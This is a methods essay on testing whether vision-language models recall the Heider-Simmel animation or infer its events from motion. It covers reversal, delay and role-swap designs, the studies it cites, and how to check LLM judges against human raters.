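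Torabian and Grossman's review describes a later study by Rasmussen and Jiang in which playing Heider-Simmel clips backwards changed people's judgements of how much the shapes were interacting and weakened the influence of higher-level reasoning. But judging whether two things are interacting may not require much reasoning. In a study by Shu and colleagues, also covered in the review, a program with no explicit representation of goals accurately predicted people's judgements of interaction from motion. Asking whether the shapes are interacting is therefore too easy a test for a reversed clip, and the tester should ask the model to describe the events instead.

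The 1944 paper has no counts for most of the reversed scenes, so a tester who uses the reversed film has to collect new human answers for comparison.

### Which changes in motion alter people's readings

In *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution* (2021), Schuster, Fraser and colleagues examined which features of motion are associated with viewers clearly recognising the intended action. They asked 51 people to drag two triangles around a touchscreen to show mocking, seducing, surprising, following or fighting. Another 37 people watched a selection of the clips and rated how well each of the five words fitted. A clip's accuracy score was the rating for the intended word minus the average rating for the other four.

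One important feature was jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when a shape starts and stops abruptly. Clips with jerk one standard deviation above average scored 1.03 points lower for mocking, seducing and surprising, but 0.62 points higher for following and fighting, mostly because of the fighting clips. Smoothing the motion of a fight could therefore make it look less like a fight, and adding jitter to a scene of mockery could make the mockery harder to recognize.

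Ten features, including speed, acceleration, rotation and path shape, together explained only 37% of the variation in accuracy in clips that Schuster and colleagues had set aside for testing. They compared clips that differed in many ways instead of changing one feature of the same clip, so their results suggest which alterations matter but don't prove it. Viewers did better when a clip's jerk was close to that of their own animation of the same word, which is another reason to use many raters.

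These results are why playback speed isn't among the harmless alterations in the table. If x(t) is a shape's position at time t, playing the clip k times as fast gives a new position y(t):

y(t) = x(kt)

Playing the animation k times as fast multiplies speed by k, acceleration by k² and jerk by k³. At double speed, jerk is eight times as high, which could make a gentle approach look like an attack.

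Reversal, by contrast, preserves speed and the magnitudes of acceleration and jerk at every point of the path, as well as the distances between the shapes and the amount of simultaneous movement. A model that classifies clips by such measures will give the same answer in both directions, even though it is using the motion. Zhang and colleagues warn about this kind of motion-pattern matching. A failure to notice reversal is therefore not enough to show recall.

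Delaying one shape partly avoids this problem. Each shape keeps its own path, speed and jerk, but no longer responds to the other. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, a review, concludes that people see richer intentions and emotions in interacting shapes than in a single moving shape. In Schuster and colleagues' data, the amount of simultaneous movement predicted accuracy for the mental-state clips but not for the following and fighting clips. A delay should therefore disrupt stories about one character influencing another the most.

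A delay can also create a new story by accident. In the earlier made-up table of coordinates, triangle A approaches circle B along the floor of the box, B moves up the wall, and A turns to follow it. If the tester delays B by one second, A passes B and goes up the wall first, and B then follows. The chase now looks more like a game of follow-my-leader. It is best to try several delays, have people describe the results, and keep the versions in which few of them see an interaction. The delayed shape also must not pass through a wall or a closed door.

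None of these versions should have a descriptive title. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* cites an experiment in which people used more mental-state descriptions when animations had titles like "Jealous Lover". Such a title could restore a story that the alteration was meant to remove.

### Vision-language models and the Frith-Happé clips

Zhang and colleagues published the most relevant results, which cover the twelve Frith-Happé clips. In their main test, they arranged the sixteen frames from each clip in a four-by-four grid and numbered them from 1 to 16. They asked each of nine models to describe each clip freely three times, using a prompt that did not mention mental states.

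The researchers removed a hint about human scores from the scoring instructions, then had three other language models score the descriptions for intention and fit. The table shows the average scores for the four mental-state clips (those about influencing another mind).

| Who described the clips | Intention (0–5) | Fit (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adults, earlier study | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.42 |
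| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Average of the nine models | 2.31 | 0.94 |

Every model scored below typical adults on both scales. The models' average was closer to that of autistic adults in the earlier study (2.9 for intention and 0.5 for fit), but Zhang and colleagues stress that this compares scores and is not a diagnosis. On the goal-directed and random clips, the models' averages were closer to those of typical adults.

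Numbering the frames barely changed the average intention score, which was 2.25 with a plain grid, but it helped some models distinguish between the types of clip. GPT-5.5's median score for the mental-state clips rose from 2 to 3, and Claude Opus 4.7's median for the goal-directed clips fell from 3 to 2.

Zhang and colleagues chose the grid after comparing several formats on three clips with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured how similar the model's scores for each format were to its scores for the full video. Similarity was 85.8% for the four-by-four grid of small frames, 88.2% for 64 separate frames, and only 48.2% for the same grid at full resolution. Three clips are too few for precise figures, but the picture size and layout clearly need to stay fixed when a tester alters the motion.

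The four models in the reversal and single-still controls were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. As the earlier table of intention scores showed, reversal barely mattered on the mental-state clips (2.65 against 2.56), while a single still lowered the score to 1.96. The scores for fit, out of 3, reveal more about the plots:

| Kind of clip | Frames in order | Frames reversed | One still |
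|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing another mind | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| Goal-directed | 1.83 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Random | 2.19 | 2.35 | 1.00 |

The baseline intention score is given as 2.65, but the four models' individual scores average 2.44, perhaps because the researchers combined the ratings differently. This gap is larger than the difference between forward and reversed frames, so that difference shouldn't carry much weight.

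### Why reversing the frames made so little difference

If the models had recognised the clips and remembered their published scripts, they would have given the same answers in both directions. But a model that recited the right script for every clip would also score close to 3 for fit, well above the 1.7 of typical adults. The best model scored 1.42, so the models can't often have recalled the scripts correctly.

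Models could still have recited a script occasionally. A model that recited one script perfectly and scored 0.5 on each of the other three clips would average about 1.1, which is close to several models' averages. The scripts may also have been in the training data without the models connecting them to a grid of small pictures.

Style cues explain more of the pattern, as the intention scores for single stills suggested. The fit scores for the random clips also support this. They fell from 2.19 to 1.00 when the models were given only a still, presumably because the models described interactions that never took place. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the motion may mainly have kept the models from inventing stories about mental states for clips that had none.

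Poor motion perception probably also played a part. A model may detect that two triangles keep meeting without identifying which meeting came first. Numbering the frames helped five models even though reversing them had almost no effect, possibly because the numbers made it clear that the grid showed a single pair of triangles at sixteen moments. That would help even a model that ignores the direction of time.

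The intention score is also a poor measure of whether a model detected the reversal. A chase played backwards still looks like one shape following another, and nearly all the viewers of the reversed 1944 film still saw human actions. So a model could interpret the reversed frames correctly and get the same intention score as it would for the original film.

The fit score is better suited to the question. The raters apparently compared descriptions of the reversed clips with the original scripts, since the scoring procedure was the same as in the main test. An accurate description of a reversed clip should usually fit the original script less well, but the average for the mental-state clips fell only from 1.08 to 1.06. However, even a single still image scored 0.73, so the score had little room to fall, and there are no human ratings to show how far it should have fallen.

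Each control was run only once, so the average for the reversed mental-state clips comes from just sixteen descriptions (four models and four clips). Raising one description's score by a point would raise that average by 0.06. The difference of 0.09 in intention between forward and reversed frames amounts to about one and a half points across the sixteen descriptions. The drop of 0.69 with a still amounts to eleven points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

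On this evidence, a mixture of style cues and weak perception of order seems more likely than recall of the scripts. This may not hold for the 1944 film, whose story is much better known than any of the twelve scripts.

### When models keep the familiar answer to an altered image

Still images provide stronger evidence that models can stick to a familiar answer. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 vision-language models on 27 classic visual illusions, changing the pictures so that the familiar answer became wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and the well-known correct answer is that they are equal. The researchers made one line longer, so that this answer was no longer correct.

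They also made control pictures without the part that causes the illusion, such as the arrowheads, and altered these the same way. They asked two opposite questions about each picture, such as whether the lines were the same and whether they were different. The model had to answer both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
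|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5's score of 4.5% is far below chance, so it was consistently giving the familiar answer. Sun and colleagues report that, on the Müller-Lyer pictures alone, it got every original right but only 1% of the altered versions. It got 55% of the altered controls right, so it could often detect the difference in length when there were no arrowheads.

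The controls also show that familiarity was only part of the problem. GPT-5's score fell by 87.3 points on the illusions and by 44.3 points on the controls, which had no famous pattern. Sun and colleagues divide the first drop by the second, and a ratio well above 1 suggests that the familiar pattern made the drop larger. The ratio was 1.97 for GPT-5, 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.13 for the smallest Qwen model, which did badly even on the altered controls. The researchers conclude that models keep giving the same answer for different reasons, including memory in some and weak vision in others.

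GPT-5's accuracy on the altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration got stronger. This is hard to explain, because a bigger difference should be easier to detect. The controls may therefore not be a clean measure of what the model can detect.

A model could also give the familiar answer without remembering a particular picture. The correct answer to the original question is yes for 25 of the 27 illusions, because the lines are equal, the colours match or the edges are straight. A model could get all 25 right by recognising that a picture looks like an illusion and answering yes. In the terms used for the Heider-Simmel film, that would be closer to using a style cue than to recall.

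When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge in the size-illusion test, its score on the altered pictures rose from 2.0% to 66.0%, but its score on the originals fell from 98.4% to 14.1%. They interpret this as a switch from memory to vision, but the model may simply have started answering "different" whenever it saw an illusion. A tester who adds such an instruction to a prompt about an altered version of the 1944 film should therefore try it on the original too. If the model no longer reports a fight in the original, the instruction has changed its answers without making them more accurate.

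These models date from 2025, and a still picture with a yes-or-no question is much simpler than a film with a plot. But the design also works for animations. The tester can reverse both the 1944 film and a new clip that people find equally easy to follow, then ask who hits whom in each. If the model answers correctly for the reversed new clip but still answers that the large triangle hits the small one in the reversed film, poor motion perception is unlikely to explain the error, and familiarity with the film is a much better explanation.

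## Swapping which shape plays which role

In a role swap, the tester keeps the trajectories from the 1944 film but exchanges the shapes, so that the small triangle or the circle does what the large triangle did. This can distinguish a viewer who follows the motion from one who just expects the biggest shape to be the bully. Unlike reversing or delaying the motion, a role swap changes only which shape plays which part in the events.

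Heider and Simmel didn't swap the shapes' roles. They thought the large triangle looked strong probably because it won the fight, more than because of its size. But their viewers' descriptions of it included "taking advantage of his size" and "picking on smaller people", and without a swap we can't tell how much its size contributed.

### Exchanging the shapes

The film has three main roles: an attacker, a defender who fights back and opens the door, and a third character who hides and flees. The three shapes can fill these roles in six ways. A model that always names the large triangle as the attacker is right in two of the six, which is no better than guessing.

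Swapping the triangles' roles without changing the positions can put a shape partly through a wall. Suppose the large triangle reaches about 2 units from its centre and the small one about 1. When they touch, their centres are about 3 units apart whichever is attacking, so the attacker still makes contact after a swap. But at the end of the fight the victim is against the wall of the box. The small triangle's centre is then about 1 unit from the wall, and the large triangle in the same position would stick about 1 unit through it. The tester should therefore leave room for the largest shape at every position, and use the same layout for the version with the original roles.

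Some movements also change meaning when the sizes change. Heider and Simmel describe two animals running in single file through high grass. If a dog is running behind a rabbit, we see a chase, but if a small rabbit is running behind a big one, we see the small one following the big one. So when a small triangle moves round the box behind a large one, a viewer might reasonably see a child following a parent. Questions about blows are safer, because the contact and the timing show who is acting on whom. Even so, people should check the answer key for the swapped clips as well as the originals.

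### What to cross and what to randomise

New clips with only two characters are easier to balance than the film. A model could use any of these five features to guess the attacker without following the motion:

| Feature | The attacker is | Guess that the feature allows |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Large or small | The big one is the bully |
| Shape | A triangle or a circle | The bully is a triangle, as in the film |
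| Colour | Red or blue | Red means danger |
| Starting side | On the left or the right | The one on the left acts on the other |
| Order in the prompt | First or second | The first one in the question is the attacker |

The tester should use every combination of these features, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions of each trajectory. Only 16 need their own video, because the last feature changes only the prompt. A model that always guesses from one feature then scores exactly 50%.

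If 32 versions are too many, the tester can code the two settings of each feature as +1 and −1 and keep the 16 versions whose codes multiply to +1. Each video then needs only one prompt. These 16 versions are enough to measure the effect of each feature and each pair of features, as long as no effect depends on three or more features at once.

Anything with no obvious connection to the attacker, such as the background shade, file number or clip order, can vary at random. But each trajectory should appear in every version, because some fights are easier to follow than others.

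The prompt should refer to the shapes by colour, as in "Which shape attacks the other, the red one or the blue one?" Asking about "the large one" draws attention to size and may be ambiguous. *Larger than Life* reports that signs of high status make people look physically bigger and signs of low status make them look smaller. If something similar happens with shapes, "the big one" in a viewer's description could mean the one that won.

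*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) uses a design of this kind with still images. Its 192 generated pictures, 16 for each of 12 actions, show a person in a red shirt and a person in a blue shirt, with one doing something to the other, such as pushing, feeding or chasing. The person acting wears red in half the pictures and blue in the other half, and the researchers balanced left and right in the same way. They also wrote sentences that name either the person acting or the other person first, and asked every question twice, with the A and B answers swapped.

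All eight open models in the main test could tell from the picture alone who was acting, with scores from 91.7% to 100%. Several of them did worse on chasing, and InternVL3.5-8B got only 6.2% of the chasing pictures right, or one in 16. Abtahi and Maksud point out that a chase can be ambiguous in a still. But guessing would get about half right, so this model was probably using a consistent wrong rule, perhaps that the person in front is the chaser.

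The order of the names mattered too. Abtahi and Maksud gave the models passive English sentences like "Blue is pushed by red", without a picture, and asked who was acting. MiniCPM-V-4.5 was right only 11.4% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 16.7%, while the three largest models were always right. A tester should therefore use short active sentences and balance the order of the names.

Yes-or-no questions can be even more misleading. In one condition that used Japanese sentences, InternVL3.5-8B accepted 99.4% of the sentences that matched the picture and 90.3% of those that didn't. If a tester asked a model like this whether the large triangle was the bully, the answer would nearly always be yes, both before and after the swap. The tester could easily mistake that for recall of the standard story.

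### Estimating how often the model follows the motion

Suppose a model calls the large shape the bully in 95% of the clips where it attacks and in 60% of the matching clips where the small shape attacks. These figures are invented. A simple way to interpret them is to assume that the model follows the motion with probability m, and otherwise ignores it and names the large shape with probability d. Then:

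P(names large | large attacks) = m + (1 − m)d = 0.95

P(names large | small attacks) = (1 − m)d = 0.60

Subtracting the second line from the first gives m = 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The model therefore follows the motion in about 35% of the clips and ignores it in the other 65%, where it picks the large shape with probability d = 0.60 / 0.65, or about 0.92. Of its 95% accuracy on the original casting, 60 percentage points came from picking the large shape regardless of the motion. With 100 independent clips of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for m would run from about 0.25 to 0.45.

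The calculation depends on four assumptions:

1. The model is equally likely to follow the motion in both kinds of clip.
2. When it ignores the motion, its preference for the large shape is the same in both.
3. When it follows the motion, it always names the right attacker.
4. Every answer names exactly one of the two shapes.

The first assumption fails if the model weighs the motion against its expectations, like the Bayesian viewer described earlier. Such a model would follow the motion more often when the large shape attacks, because the motion then matches its expectations. Clips with two shapes of equal size can test for this. Since there is no larger shape to prefer, a model with m = 0.35 should get 0.35 + 0.65/2 = 67.5% of them right. If it gets 95% right, it can identify the attacker from the motion and makes mistakes mainly when the smaller shape attacks.

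To check the second assumption, the tester can show a still from before anything moves and ask which shape is more likely to attack the other. A still has no motion to follow, so the share of answers that name the large shape directly estimates d. If the model picks the large shape in 60% of the stills instead of about 92%, its preference differs with and without motion, and the simple formula is unreliable.

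The third assumption fails if the model perceives motion poorly. If the model is right only 90% of the time when it follows the motion, the gap of 0.35 between the two percentages equals 0.8m instead of m. That raises m to about 0.44 and d to about 0.99. A model with weak motion perception may therefore rely on the motion more often than the simple formula indicates.

Answers like "they attack each other" break the fourth. Suppose the small shape attacks in 100 clips, and the model's answer is the large shape in 60, the small shape in 20 and both in 20. Counting all 100 clips gives 60% for the large shape and m = 0.35. Leaving out the 20 "both" answers gives 75% and m = 0.20. The tester should decide beforehand how to count such answers and report how many there were.

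Even if all four assumptions hold, d measures only how strongly the model prefers the large shape. It doesn't show whether the preference comes from the film.

### Why people also expect the large shape to win

People associated size with dominance long before the film, and they seem to start doing so before they can talk. *Big and Mighty* (Thomsen, 2011) tested 144 infants in five experiments with animations of two blocks, most of them with an eye and a mouth. In the first experiment, a large block and a small one each crossed a stage alone, in opposite directions. Then they met in the middle and bumped into each other. In one ending the small block bowed and moved aside, and in the other the large one did.

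Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. The 16 infants in this experiment, aged 11 to 16 months, looked at the final picture for an average of 20.0 seconds when the large block had given way and 12.0 seconds when the small one had. In a second experiment, 10-month-olds and 12- to 13-month-olds showed the same difference, but 8-month-olds did not.

Thomsen also showed each block making the same movements alone, to test whether a large block falling over is simply more interesting to watch. The difference almost disappeared (6.9 seconds for the large block and 6.3 for the small one), so the infants seem to have expected the large block to win a conflict. The groups were small, but the result held up in the second experiment, and it did not depend on having learned the standard story from a textbook.

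Older children and adults make the same prediction when asked directly. Lourenco, Bonny and Schwartz (2016), in *Children and Adults Use Physical Size and Numerical Alliances in Third-Party Judgments*, told people that two groups of simple shapes with faces both wanted something, such as a birthday cake, and asked which group would win. When the groups were equal in number, three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults all chose the larger characters more often than chance, and adults did so most consistently.

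Numbers could outweigh size, though. In a second experiment, three-year-olds and adults tended to favour two large characters over four small ones, but 30 small characters over 15 large ones. The film's one large triangle against two smaller shapes is closer to the first case. We therefore expect people to favour the triangle before anything happens.

These are predictions about who will win, not reports of who attacked. The adults in the study by Lourenco and colleagues saw only a picture, not a contest. A person can expect the large shape to win and still notice when the small one starts hitting it.

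Kenward, Berggren and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit social associations for geometric-shape agents more strongly influenced by visual form*, swapped the roles of two shapes and measured both how people described the clips and what they associated with the shapes. Some of the 138 students watched a blue ball chase, knock and crush a yellow cube, while the others watched the cube do this to the ball. No student reversed the roles when describing the clips.

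Thirty-two of the students also did a timed sorting task, which measures how closely people associate two things by how quickly they sort them with the same key. Three quarters of them linked the yellow cube more strongly with dominance, whichever shape had attacked. So people can describe an attack correctly while the look of the shapes still affects their associations. A tester should ask a model who hit whom before asking which shape seems more dominant, because the second question may measure only an association.

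The study also shows why researchers should balance shape and colour separately. The ball was always blue and the cube always yellow, so, as Kenward and colleagues acknowledge, the effect could have come from the corners, the colour or both. They didn't vary size, so their results don't show how accurately people describe a small shape attacking a large one.

### Separating the film from a general preference for size

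To find where a model's preference comes from, the tester can run the same swaps in an open field with the large and small stars suggested earlier. The tester also shows both sets of clips to people who don't know the film. The table gives invented results for clips in which the small shape attacks.

| Who answers | Names the large shape, film's shapes and box | Names the large shape, unfamiliar shapes |
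|---|---|---|
| Model, first outcome | 60% | 58% |
| Model, second outcome | 60% | 8% |
| People | 5% | 5% |

In the first outcome, the model makes the mistake almost as often with the stars, so a general preference for size is enough to explain it. People rarely make this mistake, so the model is still failing to use the motion properly, even though the film isn't the cause. In the second outcome, the model can identify a small attacker among stars but not among the film's shapes. Recall of the film is the most likely explanation, provided the model detects the motion equally well in both displays.

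If people also named the large shape in 40% of the film-like clips but only 5% of the others, the tester would have to fix the clips before drawing any conclusion about the model. The tester can also estimate the share of recall by comparing a familiar display with a disguised one, but that needs a separate calculation.

People's answers are less useful for estimating d. If they name the large shape in 98% of the clips where it attacks and 2% of those where it doesn't, then m = 0.96 and the estimate of d depends on a few mistakes. Stills from before the action starts measure people's expectations better, as they do the model's.

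The tester can also swap only the small triangle and the circle, drawing them at the same size and leaving the large triangle as the bully. The circle now opens the door for the small triangle. If a model still reports that the small triangle rescued the circle, a link between size and dominance can't explain the mistake.

Recall of the 1944 casting could explain the model's answer, but so could an expectation that round shapes are timid, which the results for the blue ball make plausible. The tester can check for that expectation with a new clip in which a square and an oval play the same two parts. The role swap will miss recall in a model that remembers only the bully, because it works only if the model knows the standard story well enough to remember who opened the door.

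### Attacker and victim in paired videos

In *Assessing Situational and Spatial Awareness of VLMs with Synthetically Generated Video*, Benschop, Dauwels and van Gemert (2026) tested something close to a role swap with realistic human figures. They made four-second clips of two people who start out facing each other before one attacks. They made 40 clips with the attacker on each side, spread over five scenes with different backgrounds or camera positions. Four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, had to say whether the person on the left or the right was attacking.

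The models often confused attacker and victim, and tended to stick to one interpretation of left and right. Benschop and colleagues then repeated the test with the person on the left in red and the one on the right in blue, and mentioned the colours in the prompt. The models made fewer mistakes, but the researchers describe them as still far from reliable, and their performance across all the tasks as only slightly above chance.

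Another task in the same study asked whether one person was following the other, which the prompt defined as walking in exactly the same direction. The four models scored between 48.8% and 57.3%, compared with an expected 50% from guessing. With 80 clips, the score from guessing has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so even the best score isn't clearly above chance.

Benschop and colleagues conclude that many of the attacker mistakes came from ambiguity about left and right rather than difficulty in tracking motion. That is plausible, but the colours may also have made it easier to keep track of the two people from frame to frame. Because red was always on the left, the test also can't separate a preference for red from a preference for the left. Putting red on each side equally often would have made it possible to tell these preferences apart.

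Some of the mistakes may also come from the scoring. A separate program converted each model's answer into "Left" or "Right", and it guessed when the answer contained neither, which happened often with Gemma3-4B. All four models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

The models in this study mixed up the roles even though it involved neither a famous film nor a deliberate difference in size. This matters to a tester using the Heider-Simmel shapes because it shows that a model can fail a role swap without recalling anything. In the m and d calculation, this kind of confusion should produce a low m with d near 0.5. If a model names the large shape in 55% of the clips where it attacks and 45% of those where it doesn't, then m = 0.10 and d = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. That model hardly uses the motion and has no preference for the large shape.

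Benschop and colleagues also recommend reporting how consistent a model is within each pair of clips. A model that always answers "left", or always blames the large triangle, gets half of the clips right but never both clips in a pair.

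## Scoring the answers and estimating the share of recall

A tester can score a model's description of a clip in three ways:

- Mental-state words: the answer gives the shapes wishes, feelings or beliefs.
- Match with the standard story: the large triangle is the aggressor, and the small triangle and the circle are together on the other side.
- Match with the clip: the answer reports who did what to whom in this particular clip.

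The table applies these measures to four invented answers about a role-swapped clip, in which the small triangle attacks the large one.

| Answer | Mental-state words | Standard story | This clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The big triangle is a bully who wants to scare the couple." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The small triangle is angry and attacks the frightened large one." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The small triangle hits the large one until it stops at the wall." | No | No | Yes |
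| "Three friends are happily playing tag." | Yes | No | No |

Only the third measure can reveal inference, because only its correct answer changes when the motion changes. A model can produce mental-state words from a style cue alone, and it can produce the standard story from recall alone. The second and third measures give almost the same score on the unaltered film, so the third is informative only for clips with a different plot.

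People who use mental-state words aren't always accurate either. The Transmitter's *Animated theory* reports that autistic people described the Frith-Happé animations more expressively than controls did, but inaccurately. In *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind*, Moraitopoulou, Pickard and colleagues (2024) scored 163 adolescents' use of mental-state language (intentionality) separately from their accuracy. On the mental-state clips, the adolescents averaged 3.01 out of 5 for intentionality and 0.85 out of 2 for accuracy.

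Adding the scores together hides how well a description fits the clip. *Theory of Mind Mediates the Association Between Autistic Traits and Social Isolation* combines three scores into a total of 32 points, with only 8 for that fit and the other 24 for intentions and mental states. In a contamination test, a model could earn many of those 24 points with phrases that would suit almost any story about triangles.

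For the third measure, the tester can list five or six events per clip, such as "red hits blue", and mark each one as reported, contradicted or missing. An answer that reverses who attacks whom may come from the standard story, while one that leaves out the attack may only be vague.

The list can serve as an answer key only if human viewers agree on the events. Ying and colleagues checked agreement by splitting their participants into two random halves 1,000 times and correlating the halves' average answers. The correlation was 0.92 for the shapes' goals and 0.96 for their relationships, so the viewers largely saw the same things.

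### When the judge has learned the story too

Reading hundreds of descriptions takes a long time, so many researchers use a second language model, called a judge, to score them. The judge has probably also learned the standard story. If the small triangle attacks but the tested model's description has the large one attacking, the judge may mark this error as correct because it fits the story.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow an answer key that contradicts what they have learned. They replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to mark responses against the new key. Half the responses matched the key, so guessing would score 50%. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

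The judges' most common mistake was to reject responses that matched the altered key. This mistake almost disappeared when the altered key agreed with what a judge already believed, so the judges could follow the procedure. They also did worse on long-settled facts, which would include the plot of a 1944 film, than on facts that change quickly.

Swapping the bully is a milder contradiction than a random replacement, though. When the replacements were plausible, GPT-4o still got 77.1% of the science questions right. A firmer prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss on the random replacements from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

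It isn't clear whether newer judges are safer. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models may have more of this problem, but bases this on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in tasks other than judging. GPT-5's small loss suggests the opposite. The tester should therefore check the judge they plan to use.

### An audit of a judge's prompt

A tester can also bias a judge by accident. When Zhang and colleagues audited the prompt for their three judges, they found that it contained three pieces of information about each Frith-Happé clip:

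1. The kind of clip: random, goal-directed or mental-state.
2. A one-sentence summary of the script.
3. An expected range of scores, based on human averages from an earlier study. For the mental-state clips, the expected intention score was 4 to 5.

Human raters in the earlier study had also known the first two pieces of information. The third, the human averages, was not part of any human procedure. It made the comparison partly circular, because the judges saw those averages before scoring the models that the researchers would compare with them.

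Zhang and colleagues removed the expected scores and had the same judges rescore the same answers. The table shows the averages for the mental-state clips and how many of the nine models attributed the most intention to the mental-state clips and the least to the random ones.

| Measure | Frame layout | With human averages | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention (0–5) | Plain grid | 2.33 | 2.25 |
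| Intention (0–5) | Numbered grid | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Fit (0–3) | Plain grid | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fit (0–3) | Numbered grid | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Models with the expected order | Plain grid | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Models with the expected order | Numbered grid | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The expected scores had raised the intention averages slightly towards the human level. Removing them did not change the conclusion that the models scored below typical adults on these clips. The bias worked against that conclusion and would have favoured a claim that the models matched people.

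The judges still received the type of clip and the script. They needed the script to score fit, but a judge told that a clip is meant to show mental states may give the answer a higher intention score. The audit didn't test for this effect. A tester can avoid the problem by scoring mental-state words in a separate request that contains only the answer and the scoring rules.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the judges on 14 example descriptions with known scores. All three judges scored every description within half a point of its known score and gave the same scores in all five repetitions. However, the examples came from papers published in 2000 and 2002, so the judges may have been trained on them and their scores. Nobody compared the judges with human raters on the models' answers.

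Another check was whether judges favoured models from their own developer. Leaving out the 60 of 324 scores where the judge and model shared a developer did not change the median intention score for any kind of clip. This is only weak evidence against favouritism, because using the expected scores had also left those medians unchanged, even though it shifted the averages.

### Briefing a judge and checking it against people

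A few precautions make it harder for a judge to use the standard story:

- Have the tested model refer to the shapes by colour, and write the event list the same way. A judge that compares "red hits blue" with "red attacks blue" doesn't know which shape is large.
- Leave the film's title, the tested model's name, the human scores and the expected result out of the prompt.
- Score each measure in a separate request, and mix answers to different versions of the film in random order.
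- Include planted answers. The judge should reject the standard story for a clip in which the small triangle attacks, and accept an accurate description of that clip.

The tester should then draw a random sample of answers from each version of the film and have people score them without knowing which version each came from. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows why each version needs its own sample. In its constructed example, a student tests a feature that makes a model write more plainly. The LLM judge gives longer answers higher scores and the feature shortens answers, so the student finds no improvement. After scoring 15 random answers from each condition by hand and correcting for the judge's errors, the student finds that the feature helps.

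Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older correction for yes-or-no scores:

true share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers in which the judge finds the standard story. Among the answers that people scored, q₁ is the share of those with the story in which the judge finds it, and q₀ is the share of those without the story in which the judge does not find it.

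Suppose the tester replaces the film's triangles with stars, and the judge finds the standard story in 70% of the answers. The judge has no false positives (q₀ = 1), but it misses one in five answers that do contain the story, because they mention stars (q₁ = 0.8). The true share is therefore 0.7 / 0.8 = 87.5%. If the judge found the story in 90% of the answers about the original film and made no mistakes there, the share really fell by 2.5 points rather than the apparent 20.

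The human sample often has to be large. In one example from the same paper, the judge finds a match in 30% of answers, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, and a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide requires about 200 human-scored answers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a judge can replace human raters.

Human raters need checking too, especially if they learned the standard story in a psychology course. At least two people should score some of the same answers. In the study by Moraitopoulou and colleagues, one researcher scored every description without knowing who had an autism diagnosis, and a second scored 30 of them. Their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

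### People who already know the film

Human viewers' descriptions show how often the motion alone leads to a given story, provided the viewers haven't heard that story before. Psychology students are convenient participants, but they may well know it. UC San Diego's page on the film, for example, compares a psychology class's descriptions with those from 1944.

The tester should ask about familiarity after people have written their descriptions, because asking about "the Heider-Simmel film" beforehand could remind them of it. The question should cover reading or hearing about the film as well as seeing it. Reports should then state how many people were familiar with the film. *Control blindness*, for example, reports that 79 of its 81 participants had not previously seen its video of a psychology demonstration.

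People who know the film shouldn't be in the main comparison, but their answers are worth analysing separately. If they describe a role-swapped clip correctly, knowing the standard story doesn't prevent a viewer from following the motion, and familiarity alone wouldn't explain a model's failure on that clip.

### Comparing the film with a disguised version

To measure how much a model relies on the film's look, the tester can change the shapes' appearance and keep their motion. For example, the triangles can become stars, the circle a leaf, and the box an irregular enclosure with a flap. Each shape keeps its path and size, so the big shape is still the attacker, and the standard story still describes the altered film correctly with the new shapes in the same roles.

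Berry, Kean and colleagues (1992) made a similar comparison with people in *Effects of disruption of structure and motion on perceptions of social causality*, using digital effects to disrupt the film's structure, its motion or both. Each participant described only the original or one of the disrupted versions, so that seeing one version could not influence their description of another. Starting a new conversation for each answer prevents the same problem with a model.

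In the following invented example, the model gives 200 answers to each version, and 200 people who don't know the film watch each one. The percentages are the share of answers that contain the standard story, after people have checked the judge's scoring.

| Who answers | Original | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% (180 of 200) | 70% (140 of 200) | 20 points |
| People | 88% (176 of 200) | 85% (170 of 200) | 3 points |

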